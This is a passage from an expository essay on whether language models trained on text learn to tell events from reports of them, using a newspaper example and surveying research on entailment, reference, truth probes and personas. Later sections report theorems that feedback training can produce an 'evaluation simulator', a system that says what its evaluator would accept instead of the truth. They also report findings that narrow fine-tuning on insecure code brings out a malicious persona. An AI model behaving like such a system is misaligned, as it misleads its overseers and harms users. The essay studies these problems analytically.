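The result supports the case for separation because w is a latent variable. It does not appear in the text, but it affects the text's probabilities, and from these the user of an ideal predictor can recover how sentences relate to possible situations. However, w is what the speaker believes, and Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen assume that speakers say what they take to be true, which may be false. If City lost and every reporter sincerely believes they won, all the theorems still hold. Someone who thinks predictors model only the recorder can therefore cite the same result, since a reporter's beliefs are part of the recorder.

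The set-up also has no common cause across documents. The model of the corpus draws each text separately, with its own w, so nothing connects the Courier's state to the Herald's. Getting from the reporters' beliefs to the match requires the further assumption that reporters who attend the same match tend to believe the same thing about it, which is the newspaper argument again. Even then, entailment is a relation between sentences, so "City won 2–1" entails "City won" whether or not City won.

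Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard sets of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The scores distinguished entailed pairs from the others well above chance, though far from perfectly, and better predictors of text generally did better on the broad sets. In one model, performance rose sharply at around a billion tokens of training. Surprisingly, the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than others in most of the data, so the test worked only with its sign reversed. In theory, such sentences should be less likely, because a speaker should avoid a sentence that already follows from the last one. Sentences built around "and" and "or" were an exception and fit the original theory.

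The cause seems to be that writers repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something or draw a conclusion. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched several corpora for sentences that followed logically from the five before them, and checked the hits by hand. Such sentences made up 0.24% of Wikipedia and 1.88% of a collection of news articles. On rough assumptions, a speaker who avoided redundancy would produce one at most about once in 22,000 sentences (e⁻¹⁰).

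So the models had picked up something about meaning, but an investigator with the wrong theory of how people write would have read it backwards and labelled the entailed pairs as unrelated. Recovering what a text is about from its statistics requires a correct account of the recorder, which for text means an account of human habits. The more general theorem in the 2022 paper has the same limitation. It shows that any relation of meaning is recoverable if it affects the probability of some text, but it gives no procedure for recovering the relation, and there may be no computable one.

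### Words that carry their history

A predictor can represent something that rises and falls with City's results, but we still have to explain what connects its words to City. Resemblance is not enough, and the entry on causal theories suggests that a causal link may also be needed. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera.

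Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. Suppose Luke, a logic student, has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved it, so when Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. Luke has never met either man and could not tell them apart, and his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. His word still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence, the name in it would refer to nobody, as with Putnam's accidental Churchill.

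Experts can also help determine what a speaker's words mean. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, because the speaker's word "beech" means the tree botanists call a beech.

A common argument against language models is that they receive only strings of symbols, which do not by themselves determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in a corpus have histories. A journalist who had seen City play wrote "City", other people copied it, and a crawler collected it. If the model's use of the word continues that chain in the right way, the word refers to the club, even if the model cannot retrace the chain. Whether its use continues the chain depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, and they argue only that its ordinary-looking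 use of language is some reason to think it does. They also leave aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

On this account, the writers and editors between the match and the model connect the model's words to the match, as the lens connects a photograph to Judy. A camera that only blocked the view could not make that connection. The account also keeps the event and the report distinct, because the Courier's misprint can be wrong about City's match only if it is about that match.

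This argument gives much less support to the claim that a predictor distinguishes events from reports. Luke successfully refers to Peano but is wrong about him, and he doesn't represent the sentence he read as one report among others. A model that had read only the Courier's misprint would be in the same position. Both can refer to Peano because of the history of his name, but the ability to doubt a report comes from comparing it with other evidence.

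### Predicting more than the writer knew

A predictor that modelled only what writers know and how they express it would do badly on texts whose contents the writers did not know in advance. *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives an example. The web probably contains lists in which a number is followed by its two prime factors. A person can write such an entry by multiplying 83 by 97 and putting the product, 8,051, first. A predictor that reads from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to find the factors. If the primes are large, this becomes extremely hard, although multiplying them is still easy for the writer.

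A researcher learns the results of an experiment by running it, and a sports reporter learns the score by watching the match. A predictor that has read only a paper's methods section could not get the results from even a perfect model of the researcher's mind before the experiment, because the researcher did not know them yet. It does better if it can model the chemistry, just as predicting Sunday's headline from Saturday's team news takes a model of football.

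Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. To predict an error, a model often needs to know the right answer too. If the Courier's typist sometimes swaps the two scores, a 2–1 win will sometimes appear as 1–2 but never as 0–4. A predictor that has read 2–1 in the Herald can assign some probability to 1–2 in the Courier. To do so, it must distinguish the match result from the Courier's report of it, and combine that result with the typist's habit.

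The pseudonymous writer janus made the general point in an earlier essay, *Simulators*, which a commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes. The essay argues that a dataset can teach more than the ablest of the people in it could, because the limit is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum". The combined archive of the three papers can therefore contain evidence of how reliable they are, even if no reporter knows. Janus adds that extracting such knowledge may not be trivial.

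Several commenters object that the difficulty of a task is weak evidence of what a system will learn from it. One points out that the web must also contain worked examples of RSA encryption, so a perfect predictor would have to factor the large numbers it relies on. This commenter sees no reason to expect existing designs to become that good at prediction. Yudkowsky answers that he was rebutting a narrower claim, that a system trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. Another commenter reads the argument as one about direction, meaning that at roughly human ability, better inference still lowers the loss.

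That reading is enough here, because the case requires training to reward some separation of events from reports but does not require perfect prediction. The strength of the reward depends on the corpus. A model can save the 0.73 bits per match only when it can combine several reports of the same match, either because they appear in one context or because it retained an earlier report from training. It can gain a lot this way on a cup final that hundreds of pages describe, but a village match with one report gives it nothing to compare, and a model with limited capacity would do better to learn how village reporters write.

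## The case that text cannot settle the matter

When three newspapers report the same result for a match, they agree because of the match only if each found out the result for itself. Many newspapers take their match reports from a news agency, and if all three reprint one dispatch, they agree because of the dispatch. A predictor that has only the three papers' results cannot tell these situations apart. This is the basis for a third position, that events and reports are distinct but text does not determine which of them a predictor has learned to track.

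### One match or one dispatch

In the earlier example, City won half their matches and each paper reported the result correctly nine times in ten, with independent mistakes, so a predictor could infer the match as the common cause of the reports. The rival account keeps all these numbers and moves them one link down the chain. An agency sends out a dispatch, which announces a City win half the time, and each paper copies the dispatch correctly nine times in ten. The probability that all three papers report a win is

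0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

on either account. The other seven combinations of reports also have the same probabilities, because the sums are identical and only the name of the hidden variable differs. A million more results from the same papers would not reveal which name is right, and both accounts give a predictor the same loss.

Theorems about what next-token prediction can recover do not remove this difficulty. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) analyses when an ideal predictor's internal representations recover the latent variables behind a text, under certain assumptions and up to an equivalence class. In the newspaper example, such a guarantee would mean that the predictor recovers a two-valued hidden variable on which all three papers depend, but it would not settle whether that variable represents the match or the dispatch.

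Now let the corpus also contain the league table, which bypasses the agency and is always right, and let the dispatch be right 90% of the time. If the papers saw the match, three papers that agree are right with probability

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.729 / 0.730 ≈ 0.999

If they copied the agency, 0.999 is only the probability that they reproduced the dispatch, which may itself be wrong. The probability that they agree with the table is then

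0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.899

| | Papers saw the match | Papers copied the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers agree with each other | 82% | 82% |
| All three report a win | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| One paper agrees with the table | 90% | 82% |
| Three agreeing papers agree with the table | 99.9% | 90% |
| The Herald is wrong, given that the Courier is wrong | 10% | 50% |

The accounts differ only in the rows that involve the table. The last row is one of these, because a reader needs the table to know that a paper is wrong. If the papers copied the agency, a predictor that treats the papers as three witnesses has an average loss of 0.96 bits on the table's entry after three agreeing reports, compared with 0.47 bits for a predictor that allows for the agency. Once the table is in the corpus, training therefore rewards having two hidden variables instead of one.

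From the table and the dispatch alone, though, the predictor can learn that there are two things to track, but not which of them is the match. The table agrees with the dispatch after 90% of matches, and it would also do so if the dispatch were always right and the table were wrong one time in ten. A third independent source lets the predictor distinguish these cases. Suppose a fan who goes to every game keeps a blog and gets the result right 80% of the time because he leaves early. If the table is accurate, the blog agrees with the table after 80% of matches and with the dispatch after 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If the dispatch is accurate, the two figures are swapped.

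Independent accounts of a match let a predictor distinguish what happened from mistakes in recording it, but errors that the accounts share hide this distinction. If the fan copies his results from the table, his blog adds no further evidence about the match. If an error reached every text in the corpus, there would be no disagreement from which a predictor could learn that anything was wrong.

Real newspapers contain more evidence about their sources than the words "win" and "defeat". Copied stories share phrases, carry the agency's name and repeat its misspellings, so the text often shows that three reports have one source. Developers remove some of this evidence when they remove duplicate pages. The agency example is therefore less worrying as a description of journalism, but such clues don't help with errors that leave no such marks, like a mistaken folk remedy that thousands of people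 repeat in their own words because they all grew up hearing it.

### Errors that follow a rule

Small models allow a controlled test of whether trained models discount shared errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem. Krestnikov then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

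The correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule in the model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The second figure fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. In models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against the false rule. When texts that followed the false rule outnumbered the correct ones by 60 to 40, models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they favoured it in 90%. The pattern was similar in Wikipedia paragraphs. When Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" throughout the altered copies, models did not favour the originals.

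The advantage over random errors is modest, and on the main corpus it did not appear in models smaller than 86 million parameters. There was also an exception among the false rules. One that altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct did lose out, with the correct solution at 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models, which are far larger and learn from far more varied text.

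The result still fits the newspaper arithmetic. Random errors differ from one another, as independent reporters' mistakes do, but a consistent false rule gives a model a second source as predictable as the first. This is a little surprising in mathematics, where one can often check an answer without a witness (by multiplying factors back together, for example). Krestnikov did find that a version of the corpus with chained verification steps increased the model's preference for correct solutions, but only on a cruder measure that can overstate such preferences. A model with a 50% share also hasn't necessarily confused the two rules, since it could represent both clearly and have no basis for favouring either.

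### Authors who disagree about everything

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses an imaginary encyclopedia to show how a model can keep conflicting sources apart. The encyclopedia has three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and a third, type O, believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes down ten propositions they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles with no indication of who wrote them, and used them to train an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one token at a time. Its internal state consisted of 512 numbers.

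Andreas then sampled new articles from the network. An A-type author could have written 31% of them and a B-type author 33%, while only type O could have written the other 36%. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. Andreas could also choose the type of author by setting the network's starting state. When the network started from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type ones otherwise.

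So the network represented authors' beliefs and used them, but it had no single coherent picture of the world. Andreas adds that we shouldn't expect one, because if a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, only the authors the model represents in a particular context have beliefs about a given proposition, and the model as a whole has none.

No number of articles in Andreas's encyclopedia could reveal whether A or B is true, because the set-up contains beliefs but no facts that influence them. The authors write exactly the same articles in either case. Andreas's more general model of a corpus is similar. People's beliefs and desires produce an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces a text. The world affects the text by affecting what people believe.

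Real authors' beliefs, however, are not arbitrary. Two reporters at the same match tend to believe the same thing about it because they both watched it, and the encyclopedia leaves out this connection between events and beliefs. The experiment shows that a network can predict text well by modelling authors alone when there is nothing else to model. It is weaker evidence about predictors of real text, because they could improve their predictions by modelling what the authors saw.

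Andreas also describes an earlier experiment, with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye, in which models tracked objects and not only people. The texts were adventure games and simple laboratory instructions. Probes could recover the state of objects with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied that state. After the researchers edited a model's representation of a full beaker to represent an empty one, the model never told anyone to pour the beaker out. This is good evidence that a model can represent the world a document describes. But an adventure game describes a world that doesn't exist, and the model could represent the beaker the same way whether or not anyone had ever filled it.

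Even where text contains enough information, training may not extract it. Andreas notes that attempts to infer hidden structure from unlabelled data often produce the wrong values, partly because several answers fit equally well. In the related problem of learning grammar from raw sentences, a few dozen labelled examples improved results dramatically, and Andreas suggests labelling some documents with their authors' beliefs and goals. Such labels would help a text predictor model the recorder. Labels for match results would also help it distinguish the match from the dispatch, as the league table would.

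### The octopus

Some linguists doubt that text can teach a model even what authors mean, let alone whether they are right. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, and argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn it. In their main illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

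The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. The octopus has never come across rope or coconuts, so it can only reply with the kind of praise that B gave to similar messages. Finally a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail here because useful advice requires connecting words to objects, and the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of things.

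The argument combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about reference, and the prediction has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now handle such requests easily, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports the kind of success that the octopus was not supposed to achieve. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller outright, because chatbots have had further training on human judgments, and Bender and Koller accept that text combined with other signals could teach some meaning. But they also argued that more text would make no difference, because people constantly form new intents and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. That argument gives too little weight to generalization. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of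 Foundation Models*, were more cautious. They knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language, though they did not think it obvious that the models could.

The claim about reference is harder to dismiss, and the newspapers illustrate it on a small scale. From the papers' agreement alone, a predictor cannot rule out that each is right only 10% of the time and prints "City won" mostly after defeats. The reports would look the same in a language where "won" meant "lost". More text helps only if the other words keep their meanings. If the words for points, cheering and promotion are also swapped with their opposites, both readings fit the text again. The octopus knows how the words relate to one another, but it cannot work out from those relations which object is a coconut. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, by contrast, a word's history connects it to its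 object, even if its user cannot recognize that object. The remaining ambiguity matters little for the question of events and reports, because a predictor can distinguish what happened from what the Courier printed under either reading.

Computer programs provide a cleaner test of what form contains. Bender and Koller imagine a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do, and then asked to run one. They think it would have no chance. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, which state what a function should output for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary, because a text predictor already has to predict the expected output when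 it reaches that line of the test, and it does better if it can work out what the function returns. A test that programmers have run is like the league table, because it adds a separate record of the program's actual behaviour to the text.

Even so, tests may not be enough. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked whether a system could represent which expressions are equivalent by using "assertions", passages in code or language that give indirect clues to meaning. They proved that this is uncomputable for some languages in which meaning depends on context. The 2022 result that entailment can be recovered from an ideal language model is consistent with theirs, because it relies on the probabilities of texts and on assumptions about how speakers choose what to say.

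Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing communicative intent with the truth about the world, because speakers can be mistaken or deceptive. Even if the octopus worked out what the sender meant by every message, it would still have to decide whether the sender had really seen a bear.

### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

How much of an intended meaning a text reveals depends on the text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the dispute to a distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps from one context to another, and speaker meaning, which is what somebody intends by it on a particular occasion. Cheng and Cotterell put a number on the loss of speaker meaning. They start from H(M | U), the uncertainty about a meaning M that remains for someone who has only the utterance U and not its context. To this they apply Fano's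 inequality, a standard result that converts uncertainty into a minimum rate of error. Let e be the probability that the best possible guesser is wrong, and let there be n possible meanings. Then

H₂(e) + e · log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(M | U)

H₂(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is right. The inequality holds because a person who has made a guess could learn the intended meaning by finding out whether the guess was right and, if not, which of the other n − 1 meanings was correct. The information in those two answers must be at least as great as the uncertainty that the utterance left.

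Consider a manager who says "he won it for us" and could mean any of nine players. If the words leave one bit of uncertainty, then

H₂(e) + 3e ≥ 1

and the smallest e that satisfies this is about 0.139. No reader of the words alone, human or machine, can identify the player more than about 86% of the time. That is a best case. It requires one player to have a probability of 86% and the other eight to share the rest equally. If the bit instead comes from two equally likely players, the best guess is right only half the time.

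Cheng and Cotterell first checked the ceiling on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances identified their meaning on their own, while the other five conveyed information only in combination with the context. They changed how often each kind occurred to vary how much an utterance revealed. Small neural networks guessing the meaning from the utterance stayed below the ceiling throughout.

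Cheng and Cotterell then used Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can infer, as in "have chewing gum?" for "do *you* have chewing gum?", and 20.3% of the 904,996 lines in the data had a dropped pronoun. The task was to identify the right pronoun, out of twelve, from a language model's activations on a single line. They calculated a ceiling of about 93%. A simple rule, which picks the pronoun if it is present and guesses "I" if not, scored 85%, and none of the six models did much better. Three of the six had also been trained on images, which made little difference. In a third experiment, people described one of three colour chips so that a partner could pick it out. The ceiling for recovering the colour to within a moderate tolerance was 70%, and again no model exceeded it.

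The ceiling is a theorem, so the models were not expected to exceed it. The experiments are more useful for showing how much everyday language leaves to context. The subtitle test was harder than ordinary reading because it withheld the preceding dialogue, which often makes the pronoun obvious. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell think better models might come closer to the ceiling.

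Cheng and Cotterell's bound concerns intended meaning, not events. A fan's one-word message, "unbelievable", may reveal almost nothing about what he meant, even when a dozen other texts make the result of the match certain. Fano's inequality does apply to events if M stands for the result and U for everything written about it. If every newspaper copies an agency that is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result remain however many newspapers there are, and nobody relying only on them can name the winner more than 90% of the time. If each newspaper's own reporter watched the match, the uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the number of newspapers grows. How well text can determine an event therefore depends on how many independent routes lead from the event to the text, which Cheng and Cotterell's theorem does not address because it concerns a single utterance.

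### What correct answers in training cannot guarantee

Developers could try to supply the missing information by asking a model questions and rewarding correct answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee an honest model either. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if the answerer considers it the most probable one. In one of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report that a player was offside and the referee repeats this, the referee's answer is honest but not truthful. For a sufficiently capable answerer with enough information, the honest answer is also the truthful one, so rewarding correct answers looks like a sensible way to produce honesty.

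The evaluator who gives the reward also has a limited view of the world. Friedl and colleagues imagine people training a system to judge whether computer code is correct. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct, or it might become what they call an evaluation simulator and report whether the human engineer would judge the code correct. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, the two strategies earn the same reward on every example. They give different answers only later, when somebody presents code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

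One of their theorems covers the general case. Suppose that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and that the training method does not favour any one of the systems that perform perfectly in training. Then the method may produce the simulator instead of the honest system. The proof shows that the same behaviour is optimal throughout training whether the goal is to match the truth or to match the evaluator. The structure is the same as that of the match and the dispatch, except that here even perfect data leave both possibilities open.

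A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the mistakes are learnable, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Mistakes are learnable if, in some training situation, the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the evaluators check answers against the agency's dispatches, and the agency's night desk reports the wrong winner in 60% of evening matches. A system that knows City won on a Tuesday evening earns more reward by answering that City lost, which is rewarded 60% of the time. If the agency instead made unpredictable mistakes in 10% of all matches, "City won" would be rewarded 90% of the time, so the honest answer would still earn more reward.

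Both theorems concern training by feedback on answers, and they carry over only partly to text prediction. The underlying ambiguity carries over, because two accounts of what produces the data can agree on everything in the corpus and disagree elsewhere, and low loss on the corpus cannot distinguish between them. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to systems that only answer questions as well as to agents that act in the world.

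The conclusion about dishonesty does not apply to a text predictor, because its task is to predict what somebody wrote. If the Courier's night desk usually gets the winner wrong, a good predictor gives a high probability to the wrong winner in the Courier's report, which isn't dishonest. It also has to account for mistakes it can't foresee. If 10% of reports name the wrong winner at random, the predictor has the lowest loss when it gives the wrong result a probability of 10%, whereas a question-answering system can ignore the errors and give the true answer every time. An accurate predictor's outputs therefore resemble those of the evaluation simulator by design, whether or not the predictor also has a variable for the match. Once developers reward such a predictor for its answers to questions, the theorems apply directly.

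The theorems are also easy to overstate. The first shows that honesty is not certain, but it could still be likely. Among equally successful systems, real training methods tend to produce some more than others, perhaps simpler ones, and this tendency could favour either systems that track the truth or systems that track the evaluator's judgement. The second theorem requires a system that is optimal in every relevant situation, and no actual system is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address the possibility that the system has nothing corresponding to "who won". Their impossibility result covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal representations.

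## Where representations of truth come from

Researchers often find a "truth direction" in a language model's activations, along which true and false statements separate. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B separated true from false statements about animals perfectly. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction therefore comes from the model's training, not the probe.

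The direction could still represent either what is true or what an accurate kind of document would contain. How such directions form during training is some evidence about which.

### How a truth direction can form

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", that truth directions form because false statements tend to appear together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a predictor that represents the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability.

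To test whether such a pattern is enough, they generated texts of four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. One example is "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British", with each item as one token. Every subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, a text is reliable and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the list of attributes. The style of a text doesn't indicate whether it is reliable, so the only clue is whether y is correct.

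That clue helps a model predict y′. Suppose there are A possible attributes, where A is large. A model that knows the correct attributes but ignores the clue should give g(x′) a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly over the list. Its loss on y′ is then −log ρ for a reliable text and log A − log(1 − ρ) for an unreliable one. A model that tracks reliability has a loss of 0 in a reliable text and log A in an unreliable one. On average, tracking reliability saves

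−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is exactly the uncertainty about whether a text is reliable. This comes to 1 bit per text if half of the texts are reliable, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a very small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) can make the comparison. It has a single layer, in which an attention step averages information from the tokens so far. In a simplified version, training produces a matrix that turns a subject into its correct attribute minus the subject itself, and an attribute into its matching subject minus the attribute itself. If s(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and all the parts have equal weight, the sum for the first two tokens is

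[g(x) − y] + [s(y) − x]

For France and Paris, both brackets are zero. For France and Rome, the first is Paris minus Rome and the second is Italy minus France. Normalization then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. When the brackets are zero, the vector is shorter before this step, so normalization enlarges the remaining parts, including the prediction for x′, and the model assigns a higher probability to the correct attribute. After a mismatch, the nonzero brackets take up much of the length and the prediction is flatter. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model a linear probe on the first attribute can separate true from false only because of normalization.

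They then trained a version in which every part could change, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% reliable texts. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, it had memorized the attributes and gave g(x′) a probability close to 1 even in unreliable texts. True and false texts became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million texts. This happened abruptly, and at roughly the same time the model stopped giving correct attributes a high probability in unreliable texts. The separation took longer to appear when 99.9% of texts were reliable, and it never appeared when all of them were, because representing truth doesn't help a model predict a corpus without errors.

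It is less clear that real text has the pattern the hypothesis needs. Ravfogel and colleagues used 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles, which annotators had labelled as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were false. Among pairs of mentions from the same article, both were false in 0.09% of cases, twice the rate expected by chance. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "City did not win", the win is labelled false, although the sentence may be accurate. The figures therefore show that denials cluster within articles, which is weak evidence that mistakes do.

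### The same pattern in larger models

The two phases also appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained transformers with two to nine layers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. Each training text joined two true sentences or two false ones.

Llama-3-8B had no such training, yet its predictions also depended on whether the preceding sentences were true. After two false sentences, the probability it gave to the correct language was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. A linear probe on the model's middle and last layers told true sentences from altered ones with over 95% accuracy. Subtracting the average activations for false sentences from those for true sentences gives a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to the model's activations tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false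 sentences, which suggests that the direction affects what the model predicts.

Ravfogel and colleagues could follow the development of Pythia-6.9B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, because its checkpoints (copies saved during training) are public. Each prompt placed a factual statement after other statements that were either all true or all false. The researchers used the probe to classify whether those earlier statements were true or false.

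| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score (0.5 is chance) | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

The phases overlap here, since the probe improves while the model is still memorizing facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one of several possibilities.

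None of these experiments shows whether the direction represents the truth of the statement or the reliability of the document. In the four-token texts, "this attribute is correct" and "this text is reliable" are almost always true together, so one quantity can represent both. The Pythia probe classified whole contexts, so "reliable document" is the more natural description of what it detected. The Llama probe classified individual sentences, but a false sentence is also evidence of an unreliable document. To distinguish the two, researchers would need texts that mix true and false statements, such as a newspaper report that gives a correct score right after three wrong ones.

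### The truthful persona

An earlier paper, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), starts from the idea that authors who tend to be right have other things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, would be similar in these ways. A model could infer from a text whether its author belongs to the truthful group, represent that persona in its activations, and continue the text accordingly. The paper defines truth as consistency with what most experts in a field agree on.

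Joshi and colleagues' evidence came from Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama trained further to follow instructions. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and trained probes on its activations from before it began to answer. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of the cases a classifier picks out that are correct with the share of all the correct cases that it finds.) This was better than guessing but far from reliable. They think the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

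More recent work suggests that the model instead represents whether it can answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted which questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals a model would answer correctly, but they did not work for mathematical word problems. When models replied "I don't know" unprompted, it tended to be on questions with low probe scores. A persona does not explain these results well, because a question about the year Thabo Mbeki was born hardly suggests an unreliable author. It may still play a part in TruthfulQA, where the questions resemble those misinformed people ask.

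Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, meaning they trained it further on a small dataset. They used truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions, then tested the model on 164 others whose answers did not depend on the same facts. An automatic judge rated 39.0% of its answers truthful before fine-tuning, 74.4% after it, and 9.8% when the model was fine-tuned on untruthful answers instead. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer datasets did not help, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain.

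Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer to a TruthfulQA question, so the model simply learning to answer "no" might explain some of the effect. On 83 misconceptions from a different test, human ratings rose only from 54.2% to 59.4% after truthful fine-tuning, well within the margin of error. They fell to 30.7% after untruthful fine-tuning. There is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn to be generally untruthful from a few topics than that it can learn to be generally truthful.

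Research on emergent misalignment has since supported the idea that narrow training can bring out a whole character. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training and found several features that correspond to misaligned personas. The feature for a toxic persona controlled the behaviour most strongly, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's normal behaviour.

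*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can select a persona the model already represents. But this persona is malicious rather than mistaken, and the Qwen model had already been trained as an assistant, so text prediction alone may not have created it.

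To examine where a truthful persona comes from, Joshi and colleagues built corpora of equations by invented authors. Each equation used an operator with two possible meanings, so that "3 op 2" might equal 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). They chose one meaning at random and called it true. In one corpus, two authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another, each author was truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group. Probes for truthfulness worked better on new operators when the corpus contained a truthful group.

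The groups also affected what the model predicted about new authors. After a new author had used the true meanings of three operators, the model predicted the true meaning for a fourth. Without the groups, it predicted the false meaning for even the most truthful new author, because the most similar familiar author used that meaning. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations before it answered, whichever kind of author was writing. The model seems to compute both answers and then select the one that suits the author.

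The experiment supports the claim that models learn groups of authors, but it doesn't show that they learn which group is right. The researchers assigned the word "true" at random, so swapping the labels would leave the equations unchanged. As in Andreas's encyclopedia, the authors' beliefs have no connection to anything outside the text.

### What a judgement of reliability requires

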